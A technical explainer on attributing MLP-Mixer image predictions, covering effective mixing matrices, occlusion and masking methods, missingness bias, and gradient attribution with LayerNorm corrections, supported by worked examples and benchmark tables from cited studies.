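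The other part is the biases, and leaving them out could be a serious mistake. In *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) rewrote trained convolutional networks as one matrix times the image plus a remainder that comes from the biases, then measured how well each part classified images by itself. On 10,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 was right 76.7% of the time, the remainder alone 58.9%, and the matrix part alone 5.6%. The remainder can classify images because later gates multiply the biases, so it also varies with the image.

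The result doesn't transfer directly to Mixers. Li and colleagues trace the large remainder to batch normalisation, which Mixers don't use. In a small network for handwritten digits, the matrix part alone reached 99.3%. But a Mixer has biases in every MLP and in LayerNorm, so anyone who draws its effective mixing matrices should check how much of the output those matrices account for.

### 768 matrices in every layer

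The gates depend on the values in a channel, so each channel has its own effective mixing matrix. Mixer-B/16 has 768 of these matrices in each layer and 9,216 in total, compared with 144 attention maps in the base-sized Vision Transformer. The 9,216 matrices contain about 354 million numbers for one image. Their entries can be negative and their rows don't sum to one, so the entries can't be read as shares of a total.

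One obvious way to reduce them to a single map is to average over the channels, as rollout averages over heads. Because all channels share **W**₁ and **W**₂, the average has a simple form:

$$\overline{M} = \mathbf{W}_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\text{average gate of each hidden unit})\,\mathbf{W}_1.$$

This formula suggests a problem with averaging. Suppose a hidden unit's gate is near 1 in half of the channels and near 0 in the other half, but which channels are in each half depends on the image. Its average gate is then about 0.5 for every image. If most hidden units behave like this, the average map will hardly change between a dog and a bus, even though the individual matrices do. It would be easy to settle the question by measuring how much the average gates vary between images in a trained Mixer. Averaging also lets positive and negative weights cancel. Taking absolute values first prevents that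 but discards the signs, which the effective mixing matrix has and an attention map lacks.

Joining the layers is harder still, because the channel-mixing MLP between one token-mixing MLP and the next recombines all 768 channels. The output of channel 5's matrix in one layer therefore affects every channel in the next, which multiplying the averaged maps together would ignore. An exact product would need a matrix of about 22.7 billion entries to link all 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers in the table at one layer to all 150,528 at the next.

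Explaining the score for one category requires only the single row of that product that leads to the score. Mehri and colleagues compute this row with a backward pass through the network, holding the gates constant, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. (DecompX, a related method that they also ran on a large Mixer, requires an amount of computation that grows with the number of tokens.) An exact counterpart of rollout for a Mixer is therefore a kind of gradient attribution. It is specific to a category, and it needs no class token because the backward pass goes through the averaging step at the end of the network.

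### Pseudo-attention from gradients

Gradients can also produce a patch-to-patch table, without any algebra on the gates. *HyperMixer* (Mai, Pannatier and colleagues, 2022) computed the gradient of each output token with respect to each input token and called the result pseudo-attention. A large entry means a small change in the input token would change the output token a lot.

HyperMixer is a Mixer variant for text. A second, smaller network generates its token-mixing weights from the tokens, so the weights change with the input as they do in attention. Mai and colleagues compared HyperMixer with self-attention and the original token-mixing MLP on a synthetic task to see whether it had learned to mix tokens the way attention does.

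Each input in this task is a one-dimensional sequence with two triangles and two rectangles of random heights. The model must return the same shapes in the same places, but with each shape's height replaced by the average for its type. This requires passing information between the two triangles and between the two rectangles, so the correct pattern of information flow is known in advance, which is rarely true of photographs. Each model had a single mixing layer with convolutional layers before and after it, and was trained on 25,000 examples before Mai and colleagues drew its map.

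The self-attention model also has real attention weights, so its pseudo-attention could be compared with them directly. The pseudo-attention was a somewhat blurry version of the real weights, with high values at positions that belonged to the same kind of shape. HyperMixer's map looked similar. MLP-Mixer's map had the same general pattern, but with weak links between matching shapes and less pronounced peaks.

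The weak links in MLP-Mixer's pseudo-attention map may well reflect a real difference between the models. MLP-Mixer needed five to ten times as much data as the other two to reach the same error, because it has to learn to recognise each shape separately at every position. Mai and colleagues interpret the weak links as a sign that it had not yet learned strong connections.

This is the most direct evidence that an attention-like map of a Mixer can recover a real pattern, but it is modest. The researchers compared the maps by eye, on one task and with one mixing layer. Each position in their sequences also holds a single number, so each pair of positions has one gradient. In Mixer-B/16, the gradient between two tokens is a 768-by-768 matrix, and someone has to choose how to reduce it to one weight.

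Pseudo-attention and the effective mixing matrix are also different quantities. They are equal in a ReLU network, but Li and colleagues note that with a GELU, the matrix that reproduces the output is not the matrix of gradients. In the two-patch example with input (1, 2), the first hidden unit receives −1, where the gate is 0.16 but the slope of the GELU is −0.08. The top row is therefore (0.16, −0.16) in the effective mixing matrix and (−0.08, 0.08) in the gradient matrix, so patch 2 has a negative weight in the first and a positive weight in the second. Both calculations are correct, but the effective mixing matrix divides up the network's actual output, while the gradient describes how that output would respond to a small change in the input.

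### Implicit attention in Mamba and RWKV

Other networks without attention have had more thorough tests. Mamba, RWKV and Griffin are sequence models that read tokens in order and update a running state, with gates that control how much of each token they keep. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, rewrote the layers of all three as matrices that depend on the input. For one channel of Mamba, the matrix is a product of four others:

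$$H = G\,R\,S\,F.$$

F applies a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens. S holds the gates of the SiLU, a function much like the GELU that multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1. R is the recurrence written as a table whose entries give the influence of each earlier token on each later one. G is diagonal and scales each token's output by a gate that the network computes from the input. The derivation omits biases and any linear layers that don't move information between tokens.

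Wolf and colleagues tested the maps on a version of Mamba for images. They masked the highest-scored pixels first, from 10% to 90% of the image, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, as in a deletion test. The earlier formulation in the table includes only the recurrence R.

| Map (lower is better) | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, full matrix H | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer map | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
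| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Attribution built on the maps | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

Mamba scores lower than the Transformer, but this is not good evidence that its maps are more faithful, because its accuracy may fall faster when pixels are missing. The first two columns avoid this problem because they use the same model. Including the rest of the layer lowered the area for rollout from 18.8 to 12.8, so the full matrices rank the pixels much better. For RWKV, Wolf and colleagues ran masking tests on film reviews and found results comparable to those for Mamba and for BERT, a text Transformer.

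Of the four factors, only S carries over to a Mixer. The SiLU and the GELU both multiply their input by a gate, and both turn into a diagonal matrix in the same way. But S mattered least in an experiment that compared maps with people's outlines of the main object. The full matrix labelled 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 79.3% without S, 75.1% without the gate G, and 70.0% without the convolution F. Agreement with these outlines is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, but removing S had a much smaller effect than removing G or F.

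In Mamba, R and G depend on the image, so the matrix is specific to each image even without S. In a Mixer, the GELU's gates are the only part of the token-mixing MLP that varies with the image. The Mamba results show that implicit attention maps can be useful in a network without attention, but they are weak evidence about how useful a Mixer's maps would be, because most of what made Mamba's maps good has no counterpart in a Mixer.

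Wolf and colleagues count a layer as implicit attention only if its mixing weights depend on the input. A Mixer's layer meets this condition because of its GELU, but the layer in ResMLP, a related model, does not. gMLP, another related model, has a counterpart to G because it multiplies the output of its fixed mixing matrix by a second set of values from the same image. This multiplication can only scale each row of the matrix up or down, so a gMLP patch combines the other patches in the same proportions in every image, and only their overall strength changes.

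### Faults of the original, and a new one

A substitute map avoids some of the faults of attention maps. The effective mixing matrix keeps the sign of each entry, and multiplying an entry by the value of the patch it refers to gives that patch's actual contribution, so a large weight on a tiny value no longer misleads. Rollout's assumption that attention and the skip connection count equally is also unnecessary, because once the matrix includes the LayerNorm scale, it is in the same units as the skip connection and the two can be compared directly.

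A map of one layer also shares three faults with attention maps. It is the same for every category, it leaves out the channel-mixing MLPs, and in deep layers it refers to tokens that already mix information from different patches. The full backward pass with gates held constant fixes all three, but it produces an ordinary saliency map instead of a patch-to-patch table.

A more basic problem is that holding the gates constant hides any effect a patch has by changing them. In the two-patch example with ReLU and the input (1, 2), the top row of the matrix is (0, 0), so it looks as though neither patch mattered to the first output, which is 0. But if we replace patch 2's value with 0, the first hidden unit receives 1 instead of −1, its gate opens, and the output rises to 1. Patch 2 was keeping the output at zero by closing the gate, and the matrix contains only the gate's final setting. This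 is a counterexample to the argument in *SpecXAI* that, since people consider linear models interpretable, a network with piecewise linear units is "effectively" interpretable once we write down its form for a specific input.

With a GELU, the same removal raises the output by 1.00, from −0.16 to 0.84. The effective mixing matrix predicts a rise of 0.32, and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17.

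Attention maps have the same gap, because they show the final weights but not which tokens made them large or small. Holding such quantities constant can still be a good approximation. In most of Mehri and colleagues' tests on Vision Transformers, it gave more faithful attributions than ordinary gradients. But a patch that acts mainly by opening or closing gates will look unimportant on any map that holds the gates constant. Detecting its effect requires changing the patch and running the network again.

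## What does hiding parts of the image reveal?

Hiding part of an image and running the network again shows how much the prediction depended on that part. This is the most direct way to find which patches mattered to a Mixer. It also detects patches that act by opening or closing gates, which an effective mixing matrix misses. The results can still mislead, because two patches may carry the same evidence, so that hiding either one alone changes nothing. A Mixer also can't leave a patch out, so every test measures the network's reaction to whatever replaces the patch as well as to its loss.

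### Covering patches singly and in groups

The simplest method is occlusion. Run the network on the intact image and note the score for the chosen category. Then cover one patch with a fixed colour, run the network again and record how far the score falls. Restore the patch and move on to the next. The attribution for patch k is

$$a_k = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus k}),$$

where f is the category's score and **x**∖k is the image with patch k covered. A negative value means that the patch was holding the score down.

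Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two ear patches, A and B, is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. Patch C shows grass and has no effect. Covering either ear alone leaves the probability at 0.9. Occlusion therefore gives each ear a score of zero, the same as the grass, although covering both ears would lower the probability by 0.8. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, criticises occlusion for missing joint effects like this one.

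RISE hides many random patches at once. It runs the network on each masked image and scores a patch by the average result over the masks that left it visible. If each patch is visible half the time, A and B both score 0.9. C scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, because both ears are hidden in a quarter of the masks. The ears now score 0.2 higher than the grass. LIME also uses random masks, but it fits a linear formula that predicts the network's score from which regions are visible, and uses the formula's weights as the attribution.

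Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For an image, the method reveals the patches one by one in a random order and credits each with the change in score when it appears. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, whichever ear appears first gets a credit of 0.8 and the other gets 0, so each ear averages 0.4 and the grass averages 0. The values add up to 0.8, the full difference in score between the intact image and the hidden one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that occlusion scores need not add up, because occlusion tests each patch against only one combination of the others.

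Now suppose the model needs both ears. Occlusion gives each ear 0.8, for a total of 1.6, which is twice the actual difference. Each ear's Shapley value is again 0.4, and RISE again puts the ears 0.2 above the grass. Shapley values and RISE find the ears in either case, but their scores can't show whether the model needed one ear or both. To find out, we have to cover both ears together. *Sparks of Explainability* addresses this problem with Sobol indices, which divide the variation in the score across random masks into parts due to single regions, pairs and larger groups.

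Subset selection looks for a small set of regions that is enough for the prediction. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts with everything hidden and repeatedly adds the region that most improves a combined objective. One main part of the objective rewards sets that preserve the model's response when shown alone, and the other rewards sets whose removal destroys it. In the first example, where one ear is enough, the preservation part would choose one ear and then rate the other no higher than the grass. The removal part would rate the second ear above the grass, because the response collapses only when both ears are gone.

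### The cost for a 14-by-14 grid

These methods differ enormously in how many times they run the network.

| Method | Model runs for 196 patches |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 197 |
| Occlusion, every pair of patches | 19,110 more |
| RISE | Chosen by the user; 500 in Chen and colleagues' tests |
| Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling | Chosen by the user; 1,000 in Chen and colleagues' tests |
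| Plain greedy subset selection | At least 19,306, one per candidate subset |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹ |

Chen and colleagues speed up subset selection by adding one important region and setting aside one unimportant region in each round. They also divide the image into 49 irregular regions of similar colour instead of 196 patches. The procedure takes up to 1,660 runs, or 17 seconds per image on a large Vision Transformer, compared with 4 seconds for RISE. With 196 patches, it would take about 21,000 runs, or three and a half minutes at the same speed.

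### One method on five architectures

Occlusion, RISE and Kernel SHAP need only an input image and an output score, so they work whether the layers between use convolution, attention or token mixing. Chen and colleagues' method also needs the feature vector just before the final classifier, which a Mixer computes by averaging its final tokens.

Chen and colleagues ran the same methods on a convolutional network, two Transformers and two Mamba-based networks, using 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each. The table gives the deletion areas (lower is better).

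| Network | Kernel SHAP | RISE | Subset selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.194 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| ViT-L (Transformer) | 0.416 | 0.195 | 0.099 |
| Swin-L (Transformer) | 0.430 | 0.334 | 0.137 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.295 | 0.201 | 0.083 |
| MambaVision | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.057 |

The three methods ranked in the same order on every network. They also kept that order on the insertion test, which starts from a blank image and reveals the highest-scored regions first. This is good evidence that the methods carry over between architectures.

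Subset selection's advantage on the deletion and insertion tests is limited evidence that it finds the regions the model actually relies on. The search chooses regions by how the network responds when the rest of the image is black, and the tests measure much the same thing, also filling hidden regions with black. Some of the advantage therefore comes from this similarity.

Chen and colleagues did not test MLP-Mixer, ResMLP or gMLP, and neither did Nishankar and colleagues in their benchmark of eight classifiers. Both groups' occlusion-style methods could run on a Mixer, but how faithful the maps would be depends on how a Mixer reacts to gaps in the image.

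### Why a Mixer can't drop a patch

One can hide a patch from a Vision Transformer by deleting its token before the first attention layer. The softmax then spreads the attention weights over the remaining tokens so that they still sum to one. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two patches with value 2, it outputs 2. Deleting one patch raises the other's weight to 1, and the output is still 2.

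A token-mixing MLP makes no such adjustment. A hidden unit might have a weight of 1 on one patch and −1 on its neighbour. On plain sky, where both patches hold 2, the unit receives 0 and outputs 0. If the second patch is replaced with 0, the unit receives 2 and outputs 1.95, just as it would at a real edge between the two patches.

Painting the patch black doesn't avoid this. LayerNorm rescales each token before mixing, so a black patch generally reaches the token-mixing MLP with values about as large as any other patch's.

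Mixers for text have a partial solution because they must handle sentences of different lengths. Mai and colleagues describe padding each text to a maximum length and masking the padding inside the token-mixing MLP. An image Mixer could use the same mask, but it would still put a zero where there is normally a patch value. A text model is trained on inputs with such gaps, while a standard image Mixer always receives all 196 patches.

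### What the fill does to the result

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much the fill that replaces hidden patches distorts predictions in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed patches from ImageNet images by blacking them out for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and by dropping their tokens for a small Vision Transformer. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The Transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

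The same thing happened across the dataset. With half of each image black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter missing, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. Filling with the average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring caused less distortion, but it doesn't fully remove the information, because people could still roughly recognise fully blurred images.

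This distortion, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias, can make an explanation nearly useless. When they computed LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the top patches agreed across colours only slightly more than random selections would. They then removed the highest-scored patches and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing LIME's patches changed ResNet-50's predictions no more often than removing random ones, but it had a clearly greater effect than random removal on the Transformer with dropped tokens.

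Jain and colleagues found that the Transformer suffered more from missingness bias when they blacked out patches than when they dropped them, though still less than ResNet-50. With a Mixer, patches can be blacked out but not dropped. Jain and colleagues did not test a Mixer, so whether its bias is closer to the Transformer's or ResNet-50's would have to be measured.

Models without attention can differ widely in how well they tolerate missing patches. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 1% at the heaviest level of random patch removal, while that of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, fell from 97% to 58%.

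### How Mixers cope with missing patches

The most direct comparison involves ResMLP and comes from security research. *PatchCleanser* (2021) defends against attackers who place a small adversarial sticker on an image. It slides a mask over the image and checks whether the classification changes. It certifies an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks from a 6-by-6 set of positions. In the test below, each mask was 64 pixels wide and covered about 8% of the image. The networks had no special training with masks.

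| Network | Accuracy on intact images | Correct under every pair of masks | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 41.6% | 51% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 53.1% | 66% |
| Vision Transformer | 84.8% | 59.4% | 70% |

All three networks received masked pixels, so the Transformer had no advantage from dropping tokens. ResMLP's results were much closer to the Transformer's than to the ResNet's, which suggests that filling gaps need not be as damaging for this family as it was for ResNet-50. However, some of the failures must be on images where the masks hid the object, which removes real evidence. The masks also cut across the networks' patches. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that Transformers withstand hidden blocks much better when the block size is a multiple of the patch size, and the same may be true of ResMLP.

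The test did not include MLP-Mixer, and it tested only light masking. Two masks together hid at most a sixth of the image, while a deletion test removes patches until none are left.

Tests with noise, blur and similar corruptions offer only indirect evidence, and their results conflict. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that Transformers and Mixers tend to withstand corruption better than convolutional networks of similar accuracy. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) found Mixers about as robust as convolutional networks and clearly less robust than Transformers.

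Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixers on shuffled images, so their experiments also don't show how an already trained Mixer copes with a new patch order. They measure how well a Mixer can learn from images that are all scrambled in the same way. Even with every pixel scrambled across the whole image, accuracy fell by about 45%, compared with 75% for a ResNet.

### Deletion tests and the objection to blanked images

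A deletion test removes patches just as occlusion does, so the fill can affect both the explanation and its evaluation. If a Mixer reacts strongly to black squares in certain places, an occlusion map made with black squares will give those places high scores, and a deletion test with black squares will then appear to support the map. A fragile network can also make a poor explanation look good, because its prediction fails quickly whichever patches are removed. Mehri and colleagues deleted patches in random order from the inputs of seven Vision Transformer-type models. Their deletion score, which is higher the sooner a network's prediction changes, ranged from 18.3 to 32.8 across the models. A method's score therefore means little unless it is compared with random deletion on the same network. Repeating the test with a second fill would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice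 of fill.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that hiding regions comes closer to a faithful attribution than gradients alone, because it measures what the model does with and without the evidence. This is true, but the measurement is made on blanked images, and the model may behave differently on photographs.

Another solution is to train the model on blanked images so that they become familiar. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing at random, and its LIME explanations then beat random ones. In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022), training with masked patches made both a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer much more resistant to occlusion. But retraining produces a different model, which may make its predictions differently from the one someone wanted to explain. Developers can avoid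 this problem by using masking from the start and deploying the resulting model, which may be the best option for a new Mixer.

Training with masked images may help more on some datasets than on others. When *PatchCleanser* added large random masks to ResMLP's training, the share of images the model classified correctly under every pair of masks rose from 62.0% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, but only from 53.1% to 53.8% on ImageNet.

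Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct a model's outputs without changing the model itself. They wanted to prevent errors like one on a brain scan, where a classifier switched from "tumor" to "healthy" after they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumor was still visible. Their method adds one linear layer after the category scores and fits it so that predictions on masked images match those on the intact ones. It works best with a separate layer for each level of masking. On medical images, it greatly reduced the bias that masking caused in a Vision Transformer, although retraining still did better on the brain scans.

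This correction needs only the output scores, so it should work on a Mixer without modification, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test it on one. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the layer would have about a million weights, and they warn that it can overfit when there are many categories. The layer is also fitted to undo every change in prediction, even when the prediction changed because the mask hid the evidence the model had used.

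## How well do gradient methods work on a Mixer?

Standard gradient methods work moderately well on a Mixer, and the simplest, Input × Gradient, works very well after a correction to how gradients pass through LayerNorm. The main evidence is one study by Mehri and colleagues, who ran deletion tests on a large Mixer. A random ordering of the patches scored 42.0, Input × Gradient scored 54.5, and the corrected version scored 77.0 (higher is better).

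Gradients also take little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the network score every patch, whereas covering the patches one at a time takes 197 runs. Computing gradients requires no fill for covered patches, but testing the resulting scores still does.

### Four ways to turn gradients into a heatmap

The gradient of a category's score tells us how much the score would change if we changed each input number slightly. Input × Gradient multiplies each number by its gradient:

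$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the input is (2, 1), the attributions are 6 and −2, which add up to the score of 4. For a Mixer's table of tokens, the method gives one attribution per patch and channel, and summing a patch's row gives that patch's total attribution.

The method is exact for a linear formula but can fail on a curve. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. Integrated Gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline input, such as all zeros, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline **x̄** to the real input:

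$$a_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution for x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output. In theory, the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In practice, one has to approximate the integral. Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps, which takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

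Grad-CAM uses a layer inside the network. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, takes the weighted sum of the channels at each position, and sets negative sums to zero. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies every value by its own gradient, so it amounts to Input × Gradient at an inner layer. XGrad-CAM, another variant, keeps one weight per channel but bases it mostly on the positions where the channel is active.

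FullGrad extends Input × Gradient to the biases. It multiplies each bias by its gradient, as if the bias were one more input. FullGrad+ also repeats Input × Gradient at the input to every layer and adds up all the maps:

$$\text{FullGrad+} = \sum_{l}\Big(\text{Input × Gradient at layer } l \;+\; \text{bias × gradient for each bias in layer } l\Big).$$

GradCAM+ and XGradCAM+ add up maps from different layers in the same way.

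### An exact split over the final tokens

A Mixer's last two steps make one attribution exact. Let **t**ⱼ be the final token at position j, after the last LayerNorm, and let **w** and b be the classifier's weights and bias for "dog". The score for "dog" is then

$$s = b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196}\mathbf{t}_j = b + \sum_{j=1}^{196}\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{t}_j}{196}.$$

Each term of the last sum is one position's contribution, and these contributions plus b add up exactly to s. The gradient of s is **w**/196 at every position, so Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change it. At this point in the network, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Input × Gradient produce the same map, except that Grad-CAM drops the negative values.

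A Vision Transformer with a class token has no equivalent because its classifier uses only that token, so the gradient at every final patch token is zero.

The split is exact for the final tokens, but people want to know about the image patches. Suppose one channel holds evidence for "dog", with a value of 4 at patch 1, which shows an ear, and 0 at patch 2, which shows sky. A token-mixing MLP could add the update (−4, 4), which changes the values to (0, 4). The average over the two positions stays at 2, so the score for "dog" doesn't change, but the split now gives all the credit to the position of the sky.

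Training doesn't directly discourage this, because the average treats all positions alike. However, the skip connections tend to keep content in place, and in the last layers of ResMLP each patch's largest mixing weight was on itself. A map of the final tokens may therefore be roughly right for many images. One could check this by covering one patch at a time and recording which of the 196 contributions changes most.

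Grad-CAM carries the same risk in a convolutional network, but there information has to cross the image through a series of small filters. A Mixer can send it across the whole image in the first layer.

### Why LayerNorm cancels the scores

LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so scaling its input doesn't change its output. For x = (1, 3), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the output is (−1, 1). Doubling the input to (2, 6) doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the output is still (−1, 1).

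LayerNorm causes trouble for Input × Gradient, because the method's attributions sum to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs are scaled up by the same factor. LayerNorm's output doesn't change under this scaling, so the attributions must sum to zero.

LayerNorm turns any two different numbers into −1 and 1, so with only two inputs every gradient is zero. With more inputs, individual attributions can be nonzero, but they still sum to zero. For example, the input (1, 1, 3, 3) gives the output (−1, −1, 1, 1). For the last output, which is 1, Input × Gradient gives the attributions 0, 0, −1.5 and 1.5.

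Mehri and colleagues fix this by treating the standard deviation as a constant when they compute gradients. For x = (1, 3) the constant is 1, and LayerNorm becomes a plain subtraction of the mean:

$$\text{output}_1 = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 = 0.5 - 1.5 = -1, \qquad \text{output}_2 = -0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 = -0.5 + 1.5 = 1.$$

The attributions now add up to the real output, (−1, 1). In the four-number example, the attributions for the last output become −0.25, −0.25, −0.75 and 2.25, which sum to 1. (A real LayerNorm adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so without the correction the sums are very close to zero, not exactly zero.)

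In a Mixer, LayerNorm works on one token at a time, so the cancellation happens separately for each patch. If we apply Input × Gradient just before the last LayerNorm, every patch gets a score of essentially zero, whatever the image shows. If we apply it just after that LayerNorm, it gives the exact split.

Earlier layers have a less obvious version of the problem. Each MLP receives its input through a LayerNorm, while the skip connection bypasses both. When we score the tokens entering a token-mixing MLP, a patch's effect through that MLP therefore adds nothing to the patch's total, which reflects only its effect through the skip connection. This is a serious fault because patches in a Mixer exchange information only through token mixing.

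### Why the error distorts the ranking

Mehri and colleagues use a small formula to show that such errors matter most when a network has parallel paths. Let f = a² + c, with a = 3 and c = 9, so that each term contributes 9 to the output of 18. The gradient with respect to a is 2a = 6, so Input × Gradient scores a at 18 and c at 9. It counts the product a × a twice, once for each factor, which makes a look twice as important as c. If the formula had only the first term, the doubling would do no harm, because there would be no other term to compare with a. In a network with skip connections, every layer has at least two parallel paths.

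They call a function FullGrad-complete if its output equals the sum of all inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = J_x f\cdot\mathbf{x} + \sum_i J_{b_i} f\cdot b_i,$$

where J stands for the table of gradients. Classical convolutional networks meet this condition. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and batch normalisation uses fixed statistics once training is over. Mehri and colleagues argue that this is why gradient methods worked well on those networks and poorly on Transformers.

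Integrated Gradients is designed to guarantee that attributions sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input, but it also fails on LayerNorm. With a baseline of zero, the points on the straight line to the input (1, 3) are scaled-down copies of that input. The first of 50 steps is (0.02, 0.06), where LayerNorm already outputs (−1, 1), the same as at (1, 3). The whole change in output happens before the first step, so the 50 sampled gradients miss it. Mehri and colleagues prove that any fixed number of steps fails in this way for LayerNorm by itself.

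On seven whole Transformers, the attributions from Integrated Gradients differed from the category's score by an average of 6.2, compared with 8.3 for Input × Gradient. FullGrad with all the corrections had an error of 0.0.

However, a correct sum doesn't ensure that a method ranks patches well. A method that gave the whole score to the top-left patch of every image would also have a correct sum. AliLRP, a method for Transformers that passes relevance backwards from the output, missed the score by an average of 216.1 but ranked patches better than uncorrected Input × Gradient (39.8 against 30.7 in the deletion test). The argument for the correction therefore depends on how well the corrected methods rank patches.

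### The corrections a Mixer needs

Mehri and colleagues' method, LibraGrad, changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. It holds LayerNorm's standard deviation, attention weights and the gates of GELU-type functions constant. Where the network multiplies two branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each, which removes the double counting in the a² example.

A Mixer needs only the LayerNorm and GELU rules. ResMLP has no LayerNorm, so it should need only the GELU rule, and its uncorrected gradients may be more reliable than a Mixer's. gMLP multiplies one half of its channels by the other, so it should need the halving rule as well. Mehri and colleagues did not test ResMLP or gMLP.

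They measured the importance of each rule on EVA2-S, a small Transformer, by removing rules from corrected FullGrad+ and repeating the deletion test:

| Corrections applied, on EVA2-S | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except biases | 71.5 |
| All except the GELU-type rule | 71.6 |
| All except the halving rule | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
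| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

Leaving out the LayerNorm rule removed nearly all of the benefit. The GELU-type rule hardly mattered, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to the gates often being close to fully open or fully closed. A gate in either position barely changes when its input does, so treating it as a constant makes little difference.

LayerNorm is probably the main problem in a Mixer too. The GELU rule may matter more there, because only the GELU in a token-mixing MLP makes the mixing vary from image to image. The errors also interact. EVA2-S did better without both the attention and LayerNorm rules than without the LayerNorm rule alone, so we can't work out from these figures how much each rule would contribute to the gain on a Mixer.

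### Results on a large Mixer

Mehri and colleagues tested Mixer-L, the large version of MLP-Mixer, on 1,000 random ImageNet images. In their deletion test, they recorded how often the model still gave its original prediction as they removed patches. The deletion score is 100 minus that percentage, averaged over the whole removal. Removing patches in random order scored 42.0, so the model kept its prediction 58% of the time on average.

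They also ran the test in reverse, removing the lowest-scored patches first. This version measures the average percentage of predictions that stay the same, so higher is again better. Finally, they compared the maps with outlines of the main object in 5,000 images, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

In the table, "true label" counts how often the model is right rather than how often it keeps its prediction, and "probability lost" is based on how much the predicted category's probability falls.

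| Method, on Mixer-L (higher is better) | Deletion | Deletion, true label | Probability lost | Reverse deletion | Match with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.0 | 48.7 | 25.8 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| HiResCAM | 48.2 | 54.2 | 31.3 | 63.9 | 47.4 |
| HiResCAM, corrected | 48.9 | 55.0 | 32.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.0 | 62.2 | 34.7 | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| Input × Gradient | 54.5 | 59.0 | 35.3 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
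| Input × Gradient, corrected | 77.0 | 79.6 | 51.4 | 81.6 | 68.1 |
| GradCAM+ | 57.7 | 62.2 | 37.9 | 70.6 | 52.2 |
| GradCAM+, corrected | 61.9 | 66.3 | 41.3 | 73.7 | 57.8 |
| XGradCAM+ | 58.3 | 62.8 | 38.4 | 71.3 | 53.3 |
| XGradCAM+, corrected | 65.1 | 69.1 | 43.5 | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 60.2 | 64.0 | 38.6 | 73.4 | 53.3 |
| FullGrad+, corrected | 73.1 | 76.0 | 48.9 | 80.1 | 70.1 |
| AliLRP | 60.2 | 64.6 | 41.0 | 74.3 | 58.6 |
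| DecompX | 61.8 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 74.1 | 59.6 |

The correction nearly tripled Input × Gradient's lead over random, from 12.5 points to 35.0. The other columns show a similar improvement, so the result doesn't depend on one way of scoring.

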